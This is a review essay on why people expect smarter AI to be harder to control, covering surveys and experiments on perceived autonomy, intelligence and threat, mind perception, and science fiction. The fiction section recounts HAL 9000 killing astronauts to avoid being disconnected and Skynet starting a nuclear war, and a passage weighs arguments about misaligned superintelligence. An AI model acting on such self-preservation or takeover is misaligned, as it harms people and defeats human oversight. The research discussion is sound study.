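1. Multiply the two correlations that involve autonomy: 0.42 × 0.28 = 0.118. This is how strongly intelligence and threat would correlate if autonomy were their only connection.
2. Subtract this from the actual correlation: 0.05 − 0.118 = −0.068.
3. Work out the denominator, which adjusts for the variation that autonomy has already explained: √[(1 − 0.176) × (1 − 0.078)] = 0.871.
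4. Divide: −0.068 / 0.871 = −0.08.

Swapping the roles of intelligence and autonomy gives (0.28 − 0.42 × 0.05) / 0.906 = 0.29. With 300 people, the margin of error is about 0.11 either way. People who see AI as more autonomous therefore clearly see more of a threat than others who think it is equally intelligent. How intelligent people think AI is has no clear relation to how much of a threat they see when they think it is equally autonomous.

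The same calculation works for the survey's other measures:

| | Intelligence, simple correlation | Intelligence, autonomy held fixed | Autonomy, simple correlation | Autonomy, intelligence held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to society | 0.05 | −0.08 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Threat to oneself | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Lack of control over one's life | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Powerlessness | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
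| Conspiracy beliefs | 0.09 | −0.05 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

Lack of control is the only measure that has a larger partial correlation with intelligence (0.14) than with autonomy (0.09). This gives little support to the slope claim, because participants were asked whether AI makes important areas of their own lives, such as work or family, feel uncontrollable. Someone who expects a very capable AI to take their job could strongly agree while believing that the employer can switch the system off at any time. The gap between the two correlations is also well within the margin of error, and the average answer was only 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 7, so most participants hardly had this feeling.

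The near-zero correlation between perceived intelligence and threat to society (*r* = 0.05) seems to come from two tendencies that cancel out. People who thought AI was more intelligent also thought it was more autonomous, and greater perceived autonomy was associated with more perceived threat. They also thought its interests were closer to those of humans (*r* = 0.35), which was associated with less perceived threat (*r* = −0.28). A regression on all three traits, again calculated from the published correlations, splits the 0.05 into roughly +0.12 through autonomy, −0.11 through shared interests, and +0.04 from intelligence itself.

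That complicates the conclusion that people don't fear intelligence. Someone may hear that AI is intelligent, conclude that it is autonomous, and fear its autonomy. Intelligence would then be a cause of the fear, but an analysis that holds autonomy fixed would leave out that part of its effect. The second step of the everyday belief, that smarter AI will act more on its own, would work this way. A survey taken at one time can't establish whether people reason in that order or whether their opinions about intelligence and autonomy both come from something else, such as the news they read.

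Respondents also made little distinction between people misusing AI and AI acting on its own. Belief in conspiracy theories with human plotters correlated at 0.78 with belief in those where AI was the plotter, so Zhao and colleagues treated the two as one scale.

### Independence and whose interests AI serves

Zhao and colleagues followed the survey with three experiments that varied autonomy and interdependence but not intelligence, which had been unrelated to conspiracy beliefs in the survey. In the first, 400 Americans read about ShopWise, a fictional system that recommends products in a shopping app. The descriptions differed in whether the system needed instructions from users and whether it was meant to serve users or the app's developers. Participants then described what using it would be like and answered questions about conspiracy theories and threat.

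In the first experiment, the more autonomous version of the shopping app raised perceived threat to society from 2.66 to 3.31 on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.36). The second experiment, also with 400 Americans, tested a banking chatbot called ChatBanker. Perceived threat rose only from 2.98 to 3.19 (*d* = 0.12), which could be due to chance. The third experiment used the shopping app again, with 400 people in the United States and 397 in China, and perceived threat rose from 2.76 to 3.24 (*d* = 0.27). In all three experiments, greater autonomy raised conspiracy beliefs more than it raised perceived threat.

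In two of the three experiments, whose interests the AI served affected perceived threat more than its autonomy did. In the third experiment, changing the beneficiary from users to developers raised perceived threat by *d* = 0.56, about twice the effect of autonomy. The two traits mostly affected conspiracy beliefs separately, so an autonomous AI that served its developers generally drew no more suspicion than the two effects added together. Many participants may have been more concerned with whom the AI served than with whether it could act alone.

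The comparison between countries supports the same conclusion. Zhao and colleagues predicted that autonomy would increase conspiracy beliefs more in the United States than in China, because their descriptions of autonomy raised the possibility of privacy invasions and earlier research had found Americans more worried about privacy. The effect did not differ significantly between the two countries. Chinese participants rated the AI as more autonomous than Americans did but believed fewer conspiracy theories, which the researchers attribute to lower concern about privacy. Whether the AI served users or developers accounted for about 14% of the variation in conspiracy beliefs in China but only about 1% in the United States.

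This connection with privacy is a weakness for studying fears about loss of control. A shopping app that needs no instructions worries people partly because it must be collecting information in some other way. Some of the effect of "autonomy" therefore probably comes from fear of surveillance by companies or governments, which is a fear of misuse.

The researchers also pooled the results of all four studies. Their summary table appears to have the labels for the two traits swapped, since it links autonomy with less threat and shared interests with more, the opposite of what the individual studies found. With the labels switched back, the effect sizes closely match those studies, and the correlation between autonomy and threat to society is 0.15 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.20), equivalent to about *d* = 0.3.

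### Corion, an assistant with and without a will of its own

Pauketat and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments to separate autonomy from sentience. They started with three pilot studies of 374 Americans. In the first, people defined the two words themselves, associating autonomy with independence, freedom, decision-making and control, and sentience with feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness.

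In the second pilot, people ranked the capacities that belong to sentience and to autonomy. They connected sentience with capacities such as humanlike intelligence, emotions and self-awareness, and autonomy mainly with independence, changing one's goals and making one's own choices. Free will came up under both. So intelligence isn't an obvious part of what people mean by autonomy. They may still expect intelligent machines to be autonomous, just as people expect tall players to be good at basketball without thinking that height is part of what "good at basketball" means.

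In four experiments, 2,702 Americans read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. In the first experiment, 254 people read one of two matched sets of seven statements. One set described an autonomous Corion that could turn itself on at any time and acted completely independently, while the other described a Corion that could never turn itself on and did not act independently.

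Each set ended with a short story in which a cool breeze lowered the temperature of the room. The autonomous Corion turned itself on, dropped its goal of doing calculations and decided to read about wind and heat. The non-autonomous Corion stayed off until someone turned it on for a new calculation. Corion's job was the same in both versions, so the researchers changed its autonomy without changing its stated abilities.

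The descriptions raised the average rating of Corion's perceived autonomy from 12 to 75 out of 100 (*d* = 3.20). But they had only a small effect on perceived harm (*d* = 0.28), which was measured with statements such as one that AI may harm future generations. Autonomy also increased mind perception, the extent to which people believe something can think, plan and feel (*d* = 1.47). The mind perception scale included analytical thinking, so readers may have thought the autonomous Corion was more intelligent even though its tasks were the same. If so, the experiment didn't separate autonomy from *perceived* intelligence as cleanly as it separated autonomy from stated ability.

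In the second experiment, 256 people read a description of Corion as either having or lacking senses, moods and emotions. Neither version mentioned autonomy, but people who read the version with feelings rated Corion as much more autonomous (*d* = 1.64). They also saw AI as more harmful (*d* = 0.32) and showed more support for bans on advanced AI (*d* = 0.30).

In the third and fourth experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, everyone read about both traits in one of four combinations. Feelings still made Corion seem more autonomous, but by much less (a little over *d* = 0.4 in both), and they no longer affected perceived harm. Autonomy still increased perceived harm, by about *d* = 0.24 in the third experiment and *d* = 0.11 in the fourth.

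Pauketat and colleagues think that readers in the second experiment felt threatened by a machine with feelings because they assumed it would also be autonomous. Once the text specified how autonomous Corion was, readers had less to assume. They also mention that the news about AI may have changed by the third experiment, which took place after the release of ChatGPT. The first explanation seems more likely to be the main one, because the effect of feelings on perceived autonomy shrank at the same time. Experiments on intelligence probably face the same problem if their texts don't specify how autonomous the machine is.

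Autonomy had no detectable effect on support for bans in any of the three experiments that varied it (*d* ≈ 0.12, 0.06 and 0.01). People who saw more harm in AI were more likely to support bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. If a description raises perceived harm by only 0.11 to 0.28 standard deviations, and roughly half of that carries over to support for bans, the expected effect is about 0.05 to 0.15. Even the largest of these experiments could easily miss an effect near the bottom of that range.

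The questions about bans didn't closely match the description either. One was about a global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans, and another was about a ban on sentient AI. People alarmed by an assistant that sets its own goals might have responded more strongly to a proposal to limit what such assistants can do without permission. So these results are good evidence that reading about one autonomous assistant doesn't turn people against advanced AI in general, but weak evidence about whether fear of autonomy leads them to support rules on autonomy.

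### More autonomy without much more fear

These are the effects of describing an AI as autonomous in the six experiments, taken from the published averages and test results:

| Experiment | Participants | Effect on perceived autonomy (*d*) | Effect on perceived threat or harm (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, shopping app | 400 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Zhao and colleagues, banking chatbot | 400 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
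| Zhao and colleagues, shopping app in two countries | 797 | 1.16 | 0.27 |
| Pauketat and colleagues, Experiment 1 | 254 | 3.20 | 0.28 |
| Pauketat and colleagues, Experiment 3 | 741 | 3.3 | 0.24 |
| Pauketat and colleagues, Experiment 4 | 1,451 | 2.5 | 0.11 |

All six effects on threat are positive, but they are small and aren't consistently larger where perceived autonomy changed more. The descriptions of Corion changed perceived autonomy far more than those of ShopWise did, but raised perceived threat no more. One likely reason is that the questions about Corion's harmfulness were actually about robots and AI in general, whereas Zhao and colleagues asked about technology like the product in the text. Learning that one imaginary assistant can turn itself on gives people little reason to change their minds about all AI.

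The story that followed the descriptions may also have reduced the effect. Everyone read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues could stop. The story helped the researchers measure moral concern, one of their aims, but readers who felt sorry for Corion may have been less inclined to see AI as a danger.

Studies also differ in how much they change perceived autonomy. In *Robocalypse?*, an experiment on mixed feelings towards robots, people rated the autonomy of the high-autonomy robot at 4.55 and that of the low-autonomy robot at 4.18 (*d* = 0.26). They also found the more autonomous robot's behaviour more socially acceptable. A study with such a weak contrast could easily miss a real effect of autonomy on fear, and even a strong contrast doesn't guarantee that people will dislike the more independent machine.

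### The experiment that would settle it

No published experiment appears to have varied an AI's intelligence and autonomy separately and then measured how controllable people think it is. Pauketat and colleagues list the combination of autonomy and intelligence among the topics that still need research.

Some studies measure a sense of control, but of a different kind. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes a survey experiment about using AI for welfare, tax and bail decisions. Every version about AI mentions its benefits, and some add a warning, for example that the state may become too dependent on AI or that people may not be able to contest its decisions fully. The researchers then measure people's sense of control. This is closer to the subject than a question about threat, but the warnings are about institutions, and all of them could apply to a fairly simple program.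 In Liang and Du's *Mechanisms underlying university students' perceived AI threat* (2026), "perceived controllability" means students' belief that they can cope with the changes AI brings to their own lives.

A better experiment would compare an AI as intelligent as a typical adult with a superhuman one, as before, but also vary autonomy. Six groups would read about an assistant with the same job, human operators and off switch. At each level of intelligence, one group would read that the assistant asks for approval before every action, another that it chooses and carries out its actions without asking, and the third would be given no information about this. None of the texts would mention disobedience, because that would give away the answer, as it may have done in the robot videos. They would also leave out humanlike bodies, secret data collection and unkind bosses.

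Participants would then rate how easily the operators could notice a mistake, correct it, override a decision and switch the assistant off. Half the statements would be worded the other way round to counter agreement bias. At the end, participants would rate how intelligent and how autonomous the assistant seemed, to check that each description had changed only the trait it was meant to change.

Three possible beliefs predict different patterns in the gap in perceived controllability between the typical and the superhuman assistant. If people believe that intelligence itself makes a machine harder to control, the gap should appear at all three levels of autonomy. If they only take intelligence as a sign of independence, the gap should be wide where the text leaves autonomy open and narrow where the text specifies it. If they think intelligence matters only once a machine acts alone, the gap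 should appear for the assistant that acts without approval but not for the one that asks.

The Corion experiments make the second pattern plausible, since feelings mattered less once the text specified autonomy. The survey by Zhao and colleagues hints slightly at the first, because intelligence still correlated weakly with lack of control when autonomy was held fixed, but the question was about people's own lives. The safeguards would be identical in every version, so the experiment would test the form of the slope claim in which intelligence rises without any change in safeguards.

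The experiment would need about 4,700 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting that the gap is 0.2 standard deviations wider in one version than in another. The four Corion experiments had 2,702 participants in total. The hardest part might be getting people to believe the text. Some readers may not accept that an AI far more intelligent than any expert would wait for permission, and would rate it as autonomous whatever the description said. Researchers could see this in the ratings at the end, and it would be useful to learn that many people can't easily imagine a machine that is both very intelligent and obedient.

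## Do people judge machines by what they know of clever people?

People may expect smarter machines to be harder to control because they understand unfamiliar agents by analogy with people. A clever teenager finds ways around the rules, and a clever employee with their own plans can outwit a slower manager, so someone who pictures an intelligent AI as a similar person will expect the same from it. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton makes a more general comparison when he argues that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones.

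There is good evidence that people think about AI partly in the terms they use for one another. But no study appears to have tested whether they believe that clever people are hard to control and apply that belief to machines, so that part of the explanation is an inference. Many brilliant people also take orders from less brilliant bosses, so the analogy doesn't have to lead to fear.

### The minds people see in machines

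*Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023) reports nine studies with 3,300 online participants. In the first, 30 people rated AI systems, such as virtual assistants, and everyday tools with similar uses. They were more likely to credit the AI systems with intentions, goals and "a mind of its own". In two more studies of 30 people each, participants thought it more appropriate to be polite to AI than to tools. These samples are tiny, but the results are easy to believe now that so many people chat with AI.

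People don't have to judge a machine as they would a clever person. *Psychology of robots and AI*, a review of research on how people react to machines, describes a basic ambiguity about whether to see robots and AI as mere machines or as complete replacements for humans. The comparison with clever people should matter most when someone sees a machine as a replacement.

The standard account of how people perceive minds is *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007). Gray, Gray and Wegner asked people to compare pairs drawn from 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey covered one mental capacity, such as the ability to feel pain, or one personal judgement. The 2,399 completed surveys came from 2,040 people.

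Gray and colleagues then looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together across the characters, and found two groups:

- **Experience:** hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy.
- **Agency:** self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought.

The capacities closest to intelligence, such as thought and planning, are in the agency group. Desire, probably the capacity closest to having aims of one's own, is in the experience group. According to *I, Robot* (Müller, Gao and colleagues, 2021), people credit robots with a medium amount of agency but no experience. Taken literally, that describes a machine that can plan but doesn't want anything, unlike a clever employee with aims of their own. It would also help to explain why Pauketat and colleagues found that people who read that the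 fictional assistant Corion had feelings assumed it was more autonomous.

This is a lot to infer from a single robot studied before chatbots became common. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, also argue that the two dimensions may describe how people tell different beings apart, rather than how they think mental life is organised. If so, people could easily believe that a machine wants things without believing that it feels anything.

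### Competence, warmth and shared interests

Psychologists who study first impressions usually distinguish between warmth, which is how friendly and trustworthy someone seems, and competence, which is how capable and confident they seem. Warmth is roughly a judgement about people's intentions, and competence is about their ability to carry them out.

McKee and colleagues asked 99 people to write down their impressions of systems such as Siri and Netflix's film recommender, then used software to count the words related to warmth (about 9% of the text) and competence (11%). Another 154 people rated AI systems on five-point scales and, on average, judged them more competent than warm (*d* = 0.72). Game-playing systems scored 3.65 for competence and 2.66 for warmth. Chatbots may have changed this impression. *Humans Perceive Warmth and Competence in Large Language Models* found that people rated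 such models as more competent than humans and just as warm.

In the study of 154 people, systems that seemed more autonomous also seemed more competent, and systems whose interests seemed closer to humans' also seemed warmer. Experiments supported both links. In the last experiment, 1,040 people played a game with an AI for small sums of money. They rated the AI's competence at 3.68 if it made its choices unprompted and 3.36 if they had to press a button first (*d* ≈ 0.3). They also rated it warmer when its training gave it more reason to share.

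Experiments by McKee and colleagues show that a machine seems cleverer when it acts on its own. They don't show whether people expect a cleverer machine to act on its own, which is the everyday belief, because they didn't vary how clever the machines were. The link between autonomy and competence is therefore weaker support for that belief than it appears.

If people judge AI by warmth and competence, as they judge one another, a capable AI that shares their interests should worry them less than an equally capable one that doesn't. Competence makes an ally more useful but an enemy more dangerous. The experiments by Zhao and colleagues fit the part of this prediction about interests, since AI that served its users generally seemed less threatening than AI that served its developers.

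Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, tested something close to this prediction with 400 Americans. Each participant decided how many of 10 tokens to send to another player. The researchers tripled whatever they sent, and the other player could return as much or as little as they liked. The description of the other player varied in three ways:

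- they were either a human or an AI agent;
- they were either a "partner" who wanted what was best for the participant or an "opponent" who wanted what was best for themselves;
- their skill at the game was either 1 or 10 out of 10.

| Average number of tokens sent | Human | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | 6.31 | 6.32 |
| Opponent | 4.85 | 3.47 |

People trusted an AI partner as much as a human one, but they trusted an AI opponent much less than a human opponent. Samson and Zaleskiewicz had instead expected trust in AI to depend more on its skill. They suggest that people are especially afraid of AI with goals of its own, but they didn't measure fear, and they plan to test the idea in future studies.

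The experiment did not support the idea that a skilled opponent is worse than an unskilled one. Skill raised trust slightly overall, from 4.89 tokens to 5.56, and its effect did not clearly differ between partners and opponents. However, keeping someone else's tokens takes no skill, so a skilled opponent was no more dangerous in this game. The sample was also too small to reliably detect a difference in the effect of skill unless it was more than half a standard deviation.

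Some findings hint that people take great ability as a sign of bad intentions. Samson and Zaleskiewicz describe an experiment with a game called Coins, reported in *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022), in which people preferred AI players they saw as incompetent. They suggest that participants may have associated competence with selfishness. *The silicon service spectrum*, a study of how people perceive chatbots, found that the most and least competent ones tended to seem less warm than those in between. But in a survey by Zhao and colleagues, people who thought AI was more intelligent also tended to think its interests were closer to ours. It is still unclear whether greater intelligence makes an AI seem less friendly.

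### Machines that are too much like us

Some psychologists think people fear humanlike machines because they threaten the idea that humans are unique. Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016), in *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, showed 182 people pictures of robots and measured how much damage people thought the robots could do to humans and human identity, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 2.19 for mechanical robots, 2.62 for robots with a roughly human shape and 3.23 for androids that look like real people.

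How human the robots looked statistically explained these differences, but not how capable of feeling people thought they were. In a second study, with 51 students, androids also seemed to blur the line between humans and machines the most, which accounted for the greater perceived damage.

The results have some bearing on control, because one of the four statements on the damage scale was "I think the robot will soon control humans". But Ferrari and colleagues averaged it with three others, about the value of human existence, damage to relationships and the use of robots for evil, so a high score might have little to do with losing control.

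Müller and colleagues replicated the main result in three studies of 55 to 67 students each. In the two studies that measured perceptions of robots' minds, students who credited robots with more agency tended to expect more damage. The correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.37 across different types of robot and averaged 0.26. The margin of error for each is about 0.25, so the differences between them could easily be chance. Agreement bias could have produced some of the correlation, because every item on the damage scale was a statement to agree or disagree with.

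A machine doesn't need a humanlike body to unsettle people. In Stein and Ohler's *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind* (2017), 92 people watched two digital characters have an emotional and empathic conversation in virtual reality. Everyone saw the same recording, but some believed that humans controlled the characters and others that a computer did. The researchers also varied whether the characters seemed to follow a script or act for themselves. People found the scene eerier when they thought the characters were autonomous AI, though they rated the characters' appearance as no more or less human.

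The title refers to the "uncanny valley", the theory that robots become unsettling when they look almost but not quite human. Stein and Ohler argue that something similar happens with minds. Their experiment was about autonomy and empathy, though, and didn't vary how intelligent the characters were.

*Stay back, clever thing!* (Liebold, Ohler and Stein, 2019) dealt more directly with control. In the study, 125 people interacted with a virtual character they believed was a fully autonomous system for assessing personality. Concerns about human uniqueness and about control of the situation both predicted how threatened people felt. This suggests that the two worries can coexist, but the evidence is correlational, and control over one encounter is very different from control over AI.

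The uniqueness explanation also fits the slope claim poorly. If people dislike machines for being too similar to humans, their discomfort should be greatest when a machine is about as capable as a person, and might fall once the machine is clearly unlike one. An experiment described in PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* found a similar reversal, in which seeing a humanlike robot with ordinary abilities made people see other humans as less human, but seeing one with superhuman abilities made them see other humans as more human. The experiment wasn't about fear, but it is a reason to doubt that concern about uniqueness keeps growing as machines become more intelligent.

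### Do people expect smarter AI to be more moral?

The two accounts of how people judge others disagree about whether intelligence and morality go together. Gray and colleagues found that morality belongs with thought and planning, so a character that seems better at thinking should also seem more moral. McKee and colleagues treat morality as part of warmth, which is separate from competence. They probably disagree because "morality" can mean either the capacity to tell right from wrong or having good intentions. A clever fraudster, for example, can tell right from wrong but doesn't have good intentions.

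*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine studies, with a total of 3,895 participants, on whether people infer morality from intelligence. Myers and Everett describe an unspoken assumption, which they consider a misconception, that more intelligent AI will also be safer and better aligned with human values. In one experiment, some people read that AI is likely to become far more intelligent than any human, and others read that it will never match human intelligence. Myers and Everett then asked both groups how intelligent, moral, trustworthy and safe AI is likely to be in the future.

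This design is unusually relevant to the slope claim because it varies the level of intelligence people expect AI to reach, then measures their views on its safety. But safety and morality are different from controllability. Someone might expect a superintelligent AI to refuse bad orders because it is very moral.

Most people don't seem to expect AI's abilities to extend to ethics. YouGov found that few expect it to make complex ethical decisions better than professionals, even ten years from now.

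### Own aims or unpredictable behaviour?

"Harder to control" could mean that a smarter AI will pursue its own goal, or that it will be harder to predict. An AI that consistently pursues the wrong goal may resist correction, even if everyone can see what it is trying to do. An erratic AI may be impossible to predict but still stop when someone switches it off. The analogy with clever people mostly suggests an AI with its own goal, since outwitting someone requires knowing what you want.

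The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) ran a small survey on whether intelligence and consistent goals go together. He recruited 14 scientists he knew, who all had a PhD or were working towards one. Some of them listed a total of 60 animals and other organisms, well-known people, human institutions and machine learning models. Five participants then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He explained coherence by asking how well an entity's behaviour fits a single fixed goal, how self-consistent its goals are, and how far it avoids being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

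Within each category, participants ranked smarter entities as less coherent. They also ranked machine learning models as far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein concludes that a superintelligent AI single-mindedly pursuing the wrong goal is less likely than many people fear. He expects AI failures to look more like industrial accidents and thinks they would be easier to notice early.

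The survey is very weak evidence about public opinion. Its participants were a few specialists with similar backgrounds, and Sohl-Dickstein calls it a pilot. They largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, possibly because they understood the question differently. A commenter on *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a critique of later research on the same theory, argues that Sohl-Dickstein's wording combines at least two ideas of coherence.

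Sohl-Dickstein also points out that people may fail to understand what smarter creatures are doing. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone, but because it is smarter, we understand fewer of its actions. In that case, the rankings partly measure how hard the entities are to predict. Someone who says that smarter AI will be harder to control may likewise mean that it will be harder to predict, without believing that it has aims of its own.

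Less coherent AI isn't necessarily safer. Sohl-Dickstein suggests an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it uses coherently. If total capability rises tenfold while that share falls from 80% to 20%, effective capability still rises by a factor of 2.5. He also says complex systems are generally harder to control than simple ones, which is a reason to accept the slope claim without relying on any analogy with people.

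The survey by Zhao and colleagues suggests that people worry more about whose interests AI serves than about whether they can follow its reasoning. People who found AI's decisions easier to understand saw slightly less threat to society (*r* = −0.15), a weaker link than the one for shared interests. When each factor's correlation is calculated with the other factor held fixed, the one for understanding almost disappears (−0.02), while the one for shared interests remains (−0.24). But the interests people have in mind could be the developers' rather than the AI's, so the result doesn't show that people expect AI to have aims of its own.

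## How much of the belief comes from films and novels?

Films and novels have supplied much of the imagery people use to picture AI escaping human control, but there is much less evidence that they make people expect it to happen. In most surveys on the subject, people who watch more science fiction are no more worried about AI than anyone else, and sometimes they are less worried. The machines in the best-known stories rebel for different reasons, and in several of these stories intelligence is not the main one.

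### Why fictional machines rebel

Stories about creations that escape their makers are much older than computers. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) includes golems, the animated figures of Jewish folklore, among the forerunners of fictional robots. Some golems break free of human control.

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the creature is clever enough to learn to speak and read by secretly watching a family, and nobody ever controls him. But he turns violent because people mistreat him. Victor Frankenstein abandons him as soon as he comes to life, and strangers attack him on sight. He offers to leave for South America if Frankenstein makes him a companion, and Frankenstein agrees but later breaks the deal.

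Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) comes closer to the slope claim, although no machine in it rebels. The narrator visits a country that destroyed most of its machines long ago, after a scholar argued that they were evolving much faster than people and would eventually supplant them. He expected the passive kind of loss of control, without a battle, in which people tend and repair the machines and come to depend on them too much to give them up. Butler had raised the subject in an 1863 article, *Darwin among the Machines*, as doc.surf's *Artificial intelligence in fiction* notes.

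In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", a factory sells biological workers as cheap labour, and they eventually revolt. A scientist there secretly makes some of them more sensitive, and one robot with an unusually large brain announces that he wants no master. Audiences can blame the revolt on exploitation, on the robots' new feelings or on their intelligence.

Isaac Asimov disliked this kind of plot and called the fear behind it the "Frankenstein complex". Osawa and colleagues explain that he introduced his Three Laws of Robotics in response. Under these laws, a robot may not harm a human or allow one to come to harm, must obey people, and must protect itself, with the earlier laws taking priority. A robot that follows them can be as intelligent as the author likes and still be obedient.

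Yet Asimov also wrote one of the clearest versions in classic science fiction of the claim that smarter machines are harder to control. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), engineers weaken the First Law in a few robots, and one of them hides after an irritated man tells it to get lost. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin explains that robots are in some ways superior to people and resent taking orders from inferiors, and that only the First Law keeps them obedient.

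In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer HAL 9000 kills all but one of the astronauts after it learns that they may disconnect it. The surviving astronaut then shuts HAL down by hand. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, HAL kills because its instructions conflict. It is supposed to inform the crew truthfully, but its operators have ordered it to hide the purpose of the mission from them.

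*The Terminator* (1984) has the simplest explanation. The military network Skynet becomes intelligent, decides that all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war. Even here, Skynet can do this only because people connected it to the weapons.

Of these writers, only Butler and the makers of *The Terminator* focus mainly on the machines' growing abilities. Someone who took the plots seriously could just as easily conclude that machines rebel when people mistreat them or give them contradictory orders.

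Fiction also has plenty of clever and loyal machines, such as R2-D2 in *Star Wars*, the android Data in *Star Trek* and the robot in *WALL-E*. In *Terminator 2*, a reprogrammed Terminator takes orders from a boy. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a spring 2020 survey that asked 1,222 Americans which images they associated with AI in entertainment. Respondents chose helpful robots most often, 647 times, compared with 527 for killer robots.

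Still, a story needs something to go wrong. As Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI, says in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, "If Asimov's Laws worked perfectly there would be no story!" Writers therefore have a reason to show control failing even if they think it is unlikely. Even friendly robots tend to appear in plots where some other machine misbehaves.

### Four hopes and four fears

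*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 works of fiction and nonfiction about AI and identifies four hopes, each paired with a parallel fear. Control links the hope and the fear in each pair. For example, people hope that AI will give them power over others ("dominance") and fear that it will turn against them ("uprising"). The same military AI could do either, depending on whether its owners stay in control.

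In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) turned these ideas into eight one-sentence statements to test how familiar and believable the British public finds them. They surveyed an online panel of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the UK population, and showed the statements to those who had heard of AI. Respondents rated their feelings about each statement from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and its likelihood of coming true on another ten-point scale. The percentages for feelings and likelihood count only the top three and bottom three points of each scale.

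| Statement about what AI might do | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier (ease) | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% | 5% |
| Make people over-reliant and replace them (obsolescence) | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% | 12% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons (dominance) | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% | 7% |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than us (uprising) | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% | 16% |
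| Become the perfect friend (gratification) | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% | 26% |
| Make people prefer AI to human company (alienation) | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% | 25% |
| Let people live forever (immortality) | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% | 28% |
| Make people more machine than human (inhumanity) | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% | 30% |

The statement about uprising was the third most familiar, and almost twice as many people thought it likely as unlikely. The statement is milder than the word "uprising" suggests, because a computer could be more powerful than people and still do what they ask. Like most poll questions, it also doesn't test whether people think machines become harder to control as they get smarter.

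People tended to find the more familiar statements likelier. Across the eight statements, the correlation between the share who had heard a statement and the share who thought it likely is 0.82. Repetition could explain this by making ideas more believable, but people also talk more about things that seem likely, and eight statements are too few to show much. The question was about the media and conversation in general, so respondents could have heard the statements in the news or from a friend rather than in a film or novel.

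In the same survey, 61.8% of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. When asked why, many said that nobody consults them, that they lack the expertise or that the technology will advance whatever anyone does. One replied, "that shit's out of the bottle now". They felt powerless to influence companies, governments and scientists, rather than AI systems themselves. This feeling was also unrelated to which of the eight ideas, including the uprising story, they had heard.

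Before they saw any of the statements, 622 people described AI in their own words. A quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 people, about 2%, mentioned fiction. Films may still have taught some of the people who didn't mention fiction to think of robots, as Cave and colleagues suggest.

### Do science fiction viewers worry more?

Experts often assume that films shape what the public thinks. Those interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* expected the public to associate AI with the robot uprisings of science fiction. If such stories made people afraid, the people who watch them most should be the most worried.

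Several studies have linked robot films to less anxiety about robots. In *The Hollywood robot syndrome*, Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016) asked 379 older Americans to name up to three films with a robot in them. The more films people could recall, the less anxious they were about robots. According to Penn State's press release, *Hooray for Hollywood robots*, this seemed to hold even when the robots weren't friendly, and *The Terminator* was among the films people named most often. People who recalled humanlike or sympathetic robots had even more positive attitudes.

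According to the release, 160 people named one robot film, 129 named two and 90 named three, which adds up to the whole sample. Since everyone named at least one, the study can only compare people who remember one robot film with people who remember several. People who can name three films probably also have more interest in robots or a better memory, and either could be associated with lower anxiety.

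Studies of other groups have found similar results, however. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* (2011), an exploratory study of 287 people, found that those who had seen more robot films had more positive attitudes to robots. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 1,035 Americans about AI image generators, found that people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of the technology. Home robots and image generators pose little threat to human control, so these results don't rule out a more specific fear of superintelligence.

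Nader and colleagues asked respondents to tick the things they thought AI could do, and 228 of the 1,222 (19%) ticked "take over the world". People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely to tick it than people who didn't.

What people thought of the films seemed to matter more, though this result could easily be chance. Among the 455 respondents in Nader and colleagues' study who found entertainment media realistic about AI, 108 (23.7%) thought AI could take over the world, compared with 33 of the 175 (18.9%) who found the depictions unrealistic. Nader and colleagues report that the first group was 1.3 times more likely to believe this, with a *p*-value of 0.005, but a standard test on their published counts gives a *p*-value of about 0.19. (A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there is no relationship.)

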